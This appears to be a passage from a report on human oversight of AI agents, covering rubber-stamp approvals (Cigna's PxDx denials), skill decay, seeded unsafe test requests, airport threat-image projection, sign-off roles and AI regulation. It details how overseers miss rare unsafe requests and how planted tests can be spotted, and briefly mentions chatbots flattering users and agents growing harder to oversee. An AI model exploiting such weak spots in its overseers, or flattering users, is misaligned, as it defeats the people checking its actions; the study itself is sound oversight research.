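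At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Working 40 hours a week on nothing else, that doctor would have had about ten seconds for each. Former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor recalled it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

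Cigna replied that the story was riddled with errors. It said PxDx is simple sorting software that doesn't use AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and speeds up payment. By Cigna's count, PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna said denials come after treatment, and patients should not be billed if their provider is in its network. The provider can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also said that medical directors do review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, from Becker's, adds that the company said doctors review these claims individually and are sent no more than 50 at a time.

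Some of this is a fair defence of the software. If the list of diagnoses is sound, a doctor may have little to add in most cases, and a mistaken denial costs hundreds of dollars but doesn't kill anyone. But the 94% are claims that no doctor needed to look at, so the figure doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. A limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't show this either, because a doctor can approve 50 denials with one click.

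Wrong denials were also unlikely to be corrected afterwards. In one document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. When Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, he appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

Policyholders sued Cigna, which asked the court to dismiss the case. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of it go ahead. The judge had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, and on that basis wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request allegedly could not provide oversight. The judge also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. The parties were still taking evidence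 in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

If the reporting is accurate, even doctors who concentrated hard could not have judged medical necessity in a second or two without the patient's file. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled, which encourages speed even if no bonus depends on the count.

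### Whether overseeing agents wears down skill

The failures described so far leave the overseer's abilities intact. Mitchell and colleagues fear that these abilities also decline, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise for when it fails.

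The parts of this argument rest on very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Is it about people overseeing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take risky shortcuts | Experienced developers trusted an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | Yes |
| Overseers lose touch with the work | Developers felt distant from the code they had to review, and some found the task stultifying | Yes, but much of it is self-reported |
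| Overseers lose the skills they need | Studies of other automation and of people who write with chatbots | Mostly no |
| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Reasoning from related findings, such as users' preference for chatbots that flatter them | No |

The third claim matters most for the argument, and some of the best evidence for it comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and a tool that highlights spots on a screen differs from an agent. Still, the result makes it plausible that a developer who spends a year only reviewing code written by an agent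 will get worse at finding errors in it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them while it is still working. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more automatically and interrupt more often, which may be a useful adaptation. A study that followed the same overseers for a year and regularly tested their unaided skill would help show whether people adapt.

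### Fewer requests

Sending people fewer requests reduces habituation and leaves more time for each one. If the requests removed are those least likely to be unsafe, unsafe requests also become a larger share of what people review. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, about 23% of the requests that the automated check refused were unsafe, compared with only about 0.1% of those it approved. The research on rare targets suggests that a person who reviewed the approved requests would miss many of the unsafe ones.

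This is a good reason to send people the cases the software flags, but those people need to know what was flagged and why. In Yan's experiment, participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions a model had passed to them. The drawback of fewer requests is that the overseer never sees the dangers the software fails to flag.

### A reason before approval

Another remedy is to make overseers think before they can approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?"

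Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested related methods with 199 people who had to replace ingredients in a meal with the help of an AI system. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion with an explanation, although they still followed many. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

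Nobody in that experiment had to write down a reason or supervise an agent, so it supports the general idea more than this particular remedy. Overseers can also type "looks fine" into a blank box for reasons every time. As with renewed confirmations, they should have to answer a question that requires looking at the work, such as how many customer records a command will delete. Software can then compare the answer with a trial run.

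If forced reflection takes 30 seconds per action, overseers would need six hours to get through the 720 actions that left the sandbox in OpenAI's example. People who dislike the questions may also switch off the protection, as many Claude Code users have done with ordinary prompts. Forced reflection therefore makes sense for a handful of serious decisions a day, but not for routine commands.

### Rotating overseers

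Rotation can mean giving people short turns or changing who works with whom. Short turns help keep attention from declining over time. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European airports likewise normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. But shorter turns do little about the problem of rare threats, because a rested screener still finds that nearly every bag is harmless.

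Changing partners helps prevent procedural drift. The NTSB notes that pilots at large airlines often fly with colleagues they have just met, so they must follow the standard procedure to work together. Two people who always fly together can quietly agree to skip a step. This protection is limited, though. The NTSB also cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49% of which involved at least one deliberate departure from procedure.

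Rotation leaves the new overseer with less context than the previous one. An engineer who takes over an agent halfway through a database change may not know why it requested a certain password. Rotating between tasks, or at natural stopping points, avoids some of this. Rotation also adds staffing costs, because the two overseers' shifts must overlap while one briefs the other.

### Practising without the system

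Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills, according to The Straits Times. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator to see which skills they lose by relying on automation. When flying by hand, the pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

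People who oversee agents should therefore mainly practise judgement. A developer could diagnose a fault without an agent, or predict the effects of a database command before running it on a copy. Writing routine code by hand would probably help less. Practice slows work, so in a company that measures output, it is likely to be the first thing people drop.

Practice can also help with rare dangers. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people were more willing to report rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. A team could start each shift with a few practice requests, many of them unsafe, and tell the overseer immediately which ones they got wrong. Nobody has shown how long the benefit would last for people who approve an agent's actions.

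### Giving people time and room to refuse

None of these remedies would have helped Cigna's doctors much, because no amount of practice would let a doctor properly review a claim in 1.2 seconds. An organisation has to work out how long a real check takes and limit the number of requests to what its reviewers have time for. If a proper review took just two minutes, the 121,000 claims would have needed about 12 doctors working full time, instead of one.

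The time a careful check takes limits how many of an AI agent's requests an overseer can supervise. If each check takes five minutes and the overseer can spend four hours a day on them, the overseer can check at most 48 requests a day. If the agent sends more, the company has to hire more overseers, let software decide the less serious cases, or slow the agent down. It also has to stop judging overseers by how many requests they approve, because otherwise an overseer who approves everything to clear the queue will look like the best one on the team.

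## Testing whether overseers really check

An overseer who studies every request and one who approves everything leave the same record as long as every request is safe. To tell them apart, an organisation can search its logs for approvals that nobody could have thought through. It can also give the overseer requests that it knows to be unsafe and count the refusals. Searching the logs takes less work because they already exist, but only the deliberately unsafe requests measure how often the overseer catches a problem.

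### Signs in the log

An overseer who rarely refuses requests may not be checking them, or nearly all the requests may be safe, so the organisation first has to estimate how many were unsafe. It can have a specialist carefully recheck a random sample of approved requests. If the specialist finds no unsafe requests in a sample of 300, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals were wrong, though the overseer may still have approved every request without looking.

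Comparing overseers is more informative, provided that software assigns the requests at random. Suppose four engineers each refuse about 2% of requests and a fifth has refused none of 500. An engineer with a 2% refusal rate would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of refusing none (0.98^500). The fifth engineer may not be checking, or the other four may be refusing too often.

Decision times are useful for catching approvals made too quickly for the overseer to have read the request. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 600-word summary of test results takes two and a half minutes, so an overseer who approved it after four seconds did not read it on that screen, though they may have read it earlier in an email or a meeting. A long decision time is very weak evidence of checking, because the request may have been open while the overseer was at lunch. Overseers who know about the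 timer can also wait before they click.

Giving the same reason for 200 approvals in a row, such as "tests reviewed, no concerns", suggests that an overseer is copying and pasting. But similar requests warrant similar reasons, and varied reasons don't prove that the overseer checked, since a chatbot can write 200 different ones in a minute. A reason that doesn't fit its case, such as one that cites a test nobody ran on this version, is stronger evidence that the overseer didn't check.

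The strongest sign that an overseer did not check is a confirmation signed before the tests finished. If the overseer signed at 14:10 and the containment test ended at 15:30, its result cannot have influenced the decision. However, the clocks on the two computers may be out of sync, or the log may show when someone uploaded the results rather than when they first appeared on a screen. Someone should therefore investigate a few cases by hand before accusing anyone. If the overseer signed after the test ended, they could have read the results, but the timing doesn't show that they did.

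### Planting known unsafe cases

A seeded test places a known unsafe case among real ones to see whether the overseer refuses it. Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers did this once per person, so it measured the group but could not show which individuals were careful. A company that wants to test its own overseers has to repeat the exercise:

1. **Choose realistic cases.** The team takes them from its own incidents and near misses, and covers each kind of danger that matters. One case might be a request to copy a customer table to an outside address, with a plausible explanation.
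2. **Make them harmless.** The harness marks the case where the overseer cannot see it and discards the action whatever the answer. The team tries this out first, since the worst possible outcome is a planted command that runs.
3. **Hide them.** The cases arrive at random times and in the same format as real requests, and very few people know which they are.
4. **Record the answers.** The team also plants some odd-looking but safe requests, because an overseer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. NASA guidance on testing inspectors who look for flaws in hardware likewise covers false alarms.
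5. **Tell the overseer.** Straight after the answer, the screen reveals the test and explains the danger. If the planted case took the place of a real request, the overseer then has to check the real one.

### How many cases are enough

If an overseer's detection rate is *d*, the chance of refusing all of *n* independent unsafe cases is *d*^*n*. At a rate of exactly 90%, that chance is 5.2% for 28 cases (0.9^28) and 4.7% for 29. Twenty-nine refusals in a row are therefore the fewest that show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 90%.

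One miss makes the calculation less favourable. The chance of missing at most one case is then

0.9^*n* + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*n* − 1)

This first drops below 5% at *n* = 46, so the overseer has to refuse at least 45 of the 46. The table gives the numbers for other detection rates.

| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
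| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Aerospace companies use the same numbers to qualify people who inspect parts for cracks. According to ASTM's *Data Points*, an inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 passes, and one who misses a single crack may get 17 more and must find them all. For an inspector with a true detection rate of exactly 90%, this second chance raises the probability of passing from 4.7% to about 7.2%. A team can allow one miss and still keep this probability below 5% by planning for 46 cases from the start.

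The test also fails many good overseers. An overseer who detects 95% of unsafe cases has only a 23% chance of refusing all 29. Failing therefore doesn't prove that an overseer's detection rate is below 90%, and the sensible response is usually to test them on more cases.

ASTM stresses that the cases must be independent and of the same type and size, because inspectors find large cracks more easily than small ones. Similarly, a test with 29 obvious deletion commands would not measure whether an overseer catches data leaks. Testing also takes time. If seeded cases make up 2% of requests and an overseer answers 48 requests a day, 29 cases take about 30 working days.

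### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have more experience with seeded tests than anyone else. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark about radar operators and industrial inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports that the US aviation authority was about to introduce seeded tests at checkpoints, to make screeners more diligent and record their responses.

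The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff search the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the message that appears when a screener misses a false threat.

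Scores on these images predict how well screeners find real objects. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those whose scores on false threats were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item.

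Ranking individual screeners takes many images. About 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which about 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. For decisions that affect a screener's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. More images were needed as the average score approached the maximum, because good screeners are hard to distinguish from very good ones there. Scores may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the images, since the airport was required to replace only some of them each year. A company that reuses its planted requests would also be unsure whether a rising score reflected skill or recognition.

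The scores also make screeners look better than they are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one false threat in six lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%. Bags with few objects inflate the score much more. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers left those images out, and a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Someone attacking an AI agent would likewise hide a command in a long script, so some seeded cases should include commands hidden that way.

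### Whether seeding improves detection

Seeding might also make overseers better at spotting dangers, because they would see them more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the students found 68.0% of the rare letters in ordinary trials and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. False alarms did not increase. But when all the extra targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other rare letter. If a team plants only deletion commands, its overseers may therefore get better only at catching deletions.

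An earlier experiment was less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) simulated the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram and compared it with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Readers who saw the planted targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers saw no convincing improvement in telling real targets from false alarms. They decided against recommending a clinical trial.

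A review of 62 comparisons helps to reconcile these results. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to recognise a target does not reliably change. Seeding therefore probably works mainly by making people more willing to refuse, and a company should expect some additional false refusals. Becker's experiments could hardly have shown this increase, because the letters used in them produced almost no false alarms under any conditions.

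The review also found that people became even more reluctant to report a target when they were told after every case whether they had been right, since nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Software should therefore give overseers immediate feedback on seeded cases but not tell them each time that a routine approval was correct.

There is little evidence from real airports that seeding false threats improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used false threats detected more threats than airports that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that used them may also have differed in other ways, and the US government keeps its performance data secret. Airport experience therefore supports using seeded cases to measure detection much more strongly than it supports using them to improve it.

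### Objections to seeded tests

Seeding unsafe requests to test overseers changes how they work. If one real request in 10,000 is unsafe and 2% of requests are seeded, overseers see about 200 seeded dangers for every real one. Their score then measures how well they check with seeding, and probably overstates how well they would check without it. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen cases. A company that seeds requests only in the week before an audit will therefore learn little about the rest of the year.

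Overseers may also come to assume that any alarming request is a test. This does no harm if they refuse the request anyway, except that a real attempt to leak data also needs to be investigated. This is another reason for the screen to show immediately whether a refused request was planted.

Overseers may recognise planted cases, and their score would then measure how well they spot tests. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that fields other than airport screening may not yet be able to make convincing ones. A line of text is easier to fake than an X-ray image, but it has to fit what the agent was doing before. For example, a request for the payroll would look out of place if the agent had spent the morning on invoices. To test its cases, a team can ask colleagues to pick out the planted requests from a mixture of real and planted ones. If they do clearly better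 than chance, the cases need more work.

Secret tests can also damage trust, especially if managers punish people for their scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on theirs. An overseer who detects 90% of unsafe cases still has a 41% chance of missing at least one in a set of five, so managers who reprimand people for a single miss would often be punishing bad luck. It seems fairer to tell overseers that planted cases exist, without saying when, and to use results from a small number of cases only to judge the team as a whole. Airport screeners know about the false threats, and their scores still predict how well they do in covert tests.

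### Decisions too rare to seed

Seeding does not work for go/no-go checks. A developer that ran four checks a year and added a fake one for each would need more than seven years to collect 29 fake cases. The reviewers and the models would change over that time, so the cases would not be comparable. Reviewers would also know which models the company had really trained, so they could spot the fakes. There are three partial substitutes.

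The first test is a rehearsal with a planted fault. The team gives reviewers the evidence for an old model but swaps in a containment log from the wrong version. Everyone knows it is an exercise and will probably take extra care, so missing the fault is more informative than finding it. Anthropic wanted to rehearse its 24-hour review to find faults in the tests. A rehearsal that includes leadership can also show whether the people who decide would say no.

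Another option is for a second team to review the same raw results without seeing the first team's recommendation. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first team also found. The second team has then found two thirds of the first team's faults. If it also found two thirds of all faults, there are about 15 in total. Together the teams found 14, so about one remains.

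This estimate is usually too low, because a fault that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other. Becker and colleagues mention one laboratory study in which a second searcher reduced the share of rare targets missed and another in which it did not.

The company can also look back at what the check missed, as Anthropic did after its review. For each later failure, it asks whether the evidence available at the time showed the problem. If it did, the reviewers overlooked it, and if not, the tests need to change. Warning signs look obvious to anyone who knows what happened, so the company should give the old evidence to someone who doesn't. Looking back cannot reveal cases where reviewers wrongly refused to confirm that a system was safe, because a system that never ran has no failures to study.

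### Testing compliance with oversight duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of their own automation bias and to stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for an auditor to test compliance.

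An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but an overseer who approves everything could still meet every item. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period, for example with a seeded test, and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Langer and colleagues think this would give much better evidence, but would need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results might not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, and whether a software update or a new overseer should require a new one. Some duties are hard to test at all. An auditor can plant a wrong diagnosis,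 but people disagree about what makes a decision unfair, so a test of whether overseers notice unfairness may have no agreed answer to score against.

They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing overseers when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a company with tidy paperwork may get a clear result however badly its overseers work, so it would be better to start with a small seeded test for everyone. An overseer who refuses five out of five seeded cases shows a detection rate above 50%, while someone who approves everything would miss all five.

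An auditor needs to test more than whether overseers detect problems. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a refusal counts only if it stops the action. The auditor should follow at least one refusal to the end to see whether the action stayed blocked or a manager later reversed the decision.

Standards bodies were still working out the details in 2025. Langer and colleagues fear that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. A standard could prevent this by requiring companies to declare, before the test, how many unsafe cases they will plant and how many misses they will accept.

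## Choosing who confirms and what the law requires

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold could stiffen their rubber seals. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA wanted a signed recommendation to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice president back at the company signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

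McDonald understood the boosters, knew the evidence and had time to object. His refusal to sign did not stop the launch because somebody else could sign instead. After he told the presidential commission about the engineers' warning, Thiokol demoted him, and it reversed the demotion only after members of Congress intervened.

### What the person who confirms needs

An overseer needs to be able to recognise the faults that matter in the system being checked. A security specialist may be able to judge a sandbox but not whether a model was deceptive in its tests, so the person who signs a go/no-go check will usually need advice from several others. An overseer's score on tests with deliberately planted faults is better evidence of competence than their job title.

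The overseer also needs access to the raw logs and to the people who built the system, and ideally a way to run their own test. If they see only a summary, they can confirm only that the summary looks good. They also need time to use that access, and Cigna's doctors apparently did not have enough.

A person with the power to refuse can keep the system off until the evidence changes, and nobody can get around the refusal by finding another signatory. If a company lets a senior manager override a refusal, the manager should sign a separate record that gives reasons and includes the original refusal.

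Protection is the hardest of these to provide, because a manager can punish a refusal months later by passing someone over for promotion. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess critical safety risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel. The law does not expressly protect a refusal to sign, so an overseer who refuses would be wise to report the danger in writing.

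OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why formal protection may not be enough. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute, and told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Mowshowitz fears the case will still discourage other staff from speaking to outside evaluators. An overseer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to speak up, whatever the official reason for the dismissals.

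### Who should sign

People who could confirm that a system is in a safe state differ in what they know and what they stand to lose.

| Candidate | What they know best | What refusing may cost them | What a wrong confirmation may cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What they asked for and what their files are worth | Time | Their own data, though others may suffer more |
| Development team | How the system works and where it is weak | A launch date | Reputation and repair work |
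| Separate safety team | Test results and past failures | Goodwill inside the company | Credibility |
| Senior management | The company's plans and the price of delay | Revenue | Money, reputation, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Outside evaluator | Testing methods and faults seen elsewhere | Access or future fees | Reputation |

The user knows best whether an action matches the request but is a poor judge of risks to other people. If the user lets an agent send a customer list to an outside address, the customers bear most of the harm, and the user may never hear about it.

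Developers may be tempted to approve their own work, so a development team should not be the only one to confirm that a system is in a safe state. It should still supply evidence, and its objections should reach whoever signs. In the Challenger case, the people closest to the hardware wanted to delay a launch that managers wanted to go ahead with. A separate safety team is less attached to the launch date, although it has the same employer.

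Senior managers know the least about the tests, but they can hold back a product that the rest of the company wants to sell. For a major release, the best arrangement is probably a safety team that can block it, a senior manager who signs, and an outside evaluator who has checked some of the evidence. For a single action, the person who signs should be the one responsible for whatever the action could damage, such as the owner of a database.

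Outsiders are less independent than they look if the company chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered.

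Anthropic's arrangements include both kinds of evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It could lose both if a developer disliked its findings.

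### Adding a second signature

Suppose two overseers each catch 13.6% of unsafe requests, like the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study, and either can refuse. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one refuses an unsafe request is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 25.4%

Even in the best case, two such people let through about three quarters of unsafe requests. If each also wrongly refuses 3% of safe requests, the pair refuses 5.9% of them.

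The calculation assumes that the second person is as likely to catch a danger the first one missed as any other danger. If the missed cases are harder and the second person catches only 5% of them, the pair's detection rate is 17.9%. People may also relax because they have a partner. If each then catches only 7% of dangers, the pair catches 13.5%, no more than one person working alone.

Hospitals have tried second checks on a large scale. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received an independent check. In more than 92% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the calculated dose. Where the rules required a double check, the researchers found no clear link between checking and fewer errors.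 Where it was optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors, perhaps because the nurses who chose to check were more careful anyway.

A second person can help when both people actually check. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) gave nurses in a simulation a vial of the wrong drug. About half of the nurses working alone noticed, whereas all the pairs did. The pairs also caught a wrong dose more often (33% against 9%), but the study was too small to rule out chance for that result. In breast screening, where a second radiologist often reads each mammogram, a review by Taylor and Potts (2008) found that double reading detects more cancers. When a further step settled disagreements, the odds of detecting a cancer rose by between 2% and 15%, and fewer women had to return for more tests.

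Results are worse when both people rely on the same machine. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) had students do simulated flight tasks with a computer aid, alone or in pairs. The pairs missed events the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice, about as often as individuals did.

People may also check less well after a machine has checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to find defects in images of circuit boards. Half of them believed they were working with a robot that had inspected the boards first. When the robot missed five defects, these people found 3.3 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups spent about the same time on the boards, so the people working with the robot seem to have looked without concentrating. An overseer who knows that a classifier has already approved a command could do the same.

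A team that wants a second signature should give the second overseer the raw evidence and record that person's decision before they see the first overseer's. Having two overseers with different training also helps. Some teams may prefer to have one person check containment and the other check behaviour. This saves time, but it means only one person checks each.

### Duties to enable oversight and duties to confirm

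A rule can require a company to make oversight possible, or go further and prohibit a system from running until someone has confirmed that it is in a safe state. Most rules that apply to AI now, or soon will, only require companies to make oversight possible.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty to enable oversight | Duty to confirm a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, for providers | No, but two people must confirm certain biometric matches |
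| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Same | Yes, for organisations that use the system | No, but they must suspend use if they see a serious risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, for the company, with no named signatory |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Partly, through published governance rules | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Yes | No |

Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". That phrase applies only to how the system stops, so a hiring tool could comply with Article 14 even if it started every morning without anyone's confirmation.

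The article comes closest to requiring confirmation in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. If a camera system matches a stadium visitor to a list of banned people, staff may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They have to confirm only that match, not that the camera system as a whole is safe. Requiring separate verification at least rules out the kind of check that most of the nurses performed. EU or national law may waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the uses in which a wrong match can do the most harm.

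The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what an overseer needs, although it does not mention time or protection from retaliation. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that it presents a serious risk, which works like a veto. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. Such a chart does not show whether anybody can stop the system.

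None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. For AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

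The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary 2025 code of practice. For the most powerful models, a developer that signs the code must define an acceptable level of risk in advance, with a safety margin, and may release the model only if it determines that the risks are within that level. It must justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release. The company therefore has a duty to confirm a safe state, but it can decide internally who makes the determination. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

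California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. No official has to approve the release, and the law sets no level of acceptable risk. But a developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. California could therefore penalise a company for skipping a named executive's signature if its framework requires one before release, which gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague.

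The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it morally binding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. They agreed to have internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or prescribed testing method.

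According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor hired under the accord could supply good evidence for a go/no-go check, but a company can meet every deadline and still release a model while the auditor is investigating it.

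### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may criticise these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

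An assessment that METR published three weeks later, separately from the embedded programme, shows how much a redaction can remove. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes it harder to "check METR's work", but argues that the details would show competitors how to go faster.

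That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but readers have to trust METR on much of the argument. METR was at least allowed to list the important evidence it had to leave out. Otherwise, readers could not have known how much was missing.

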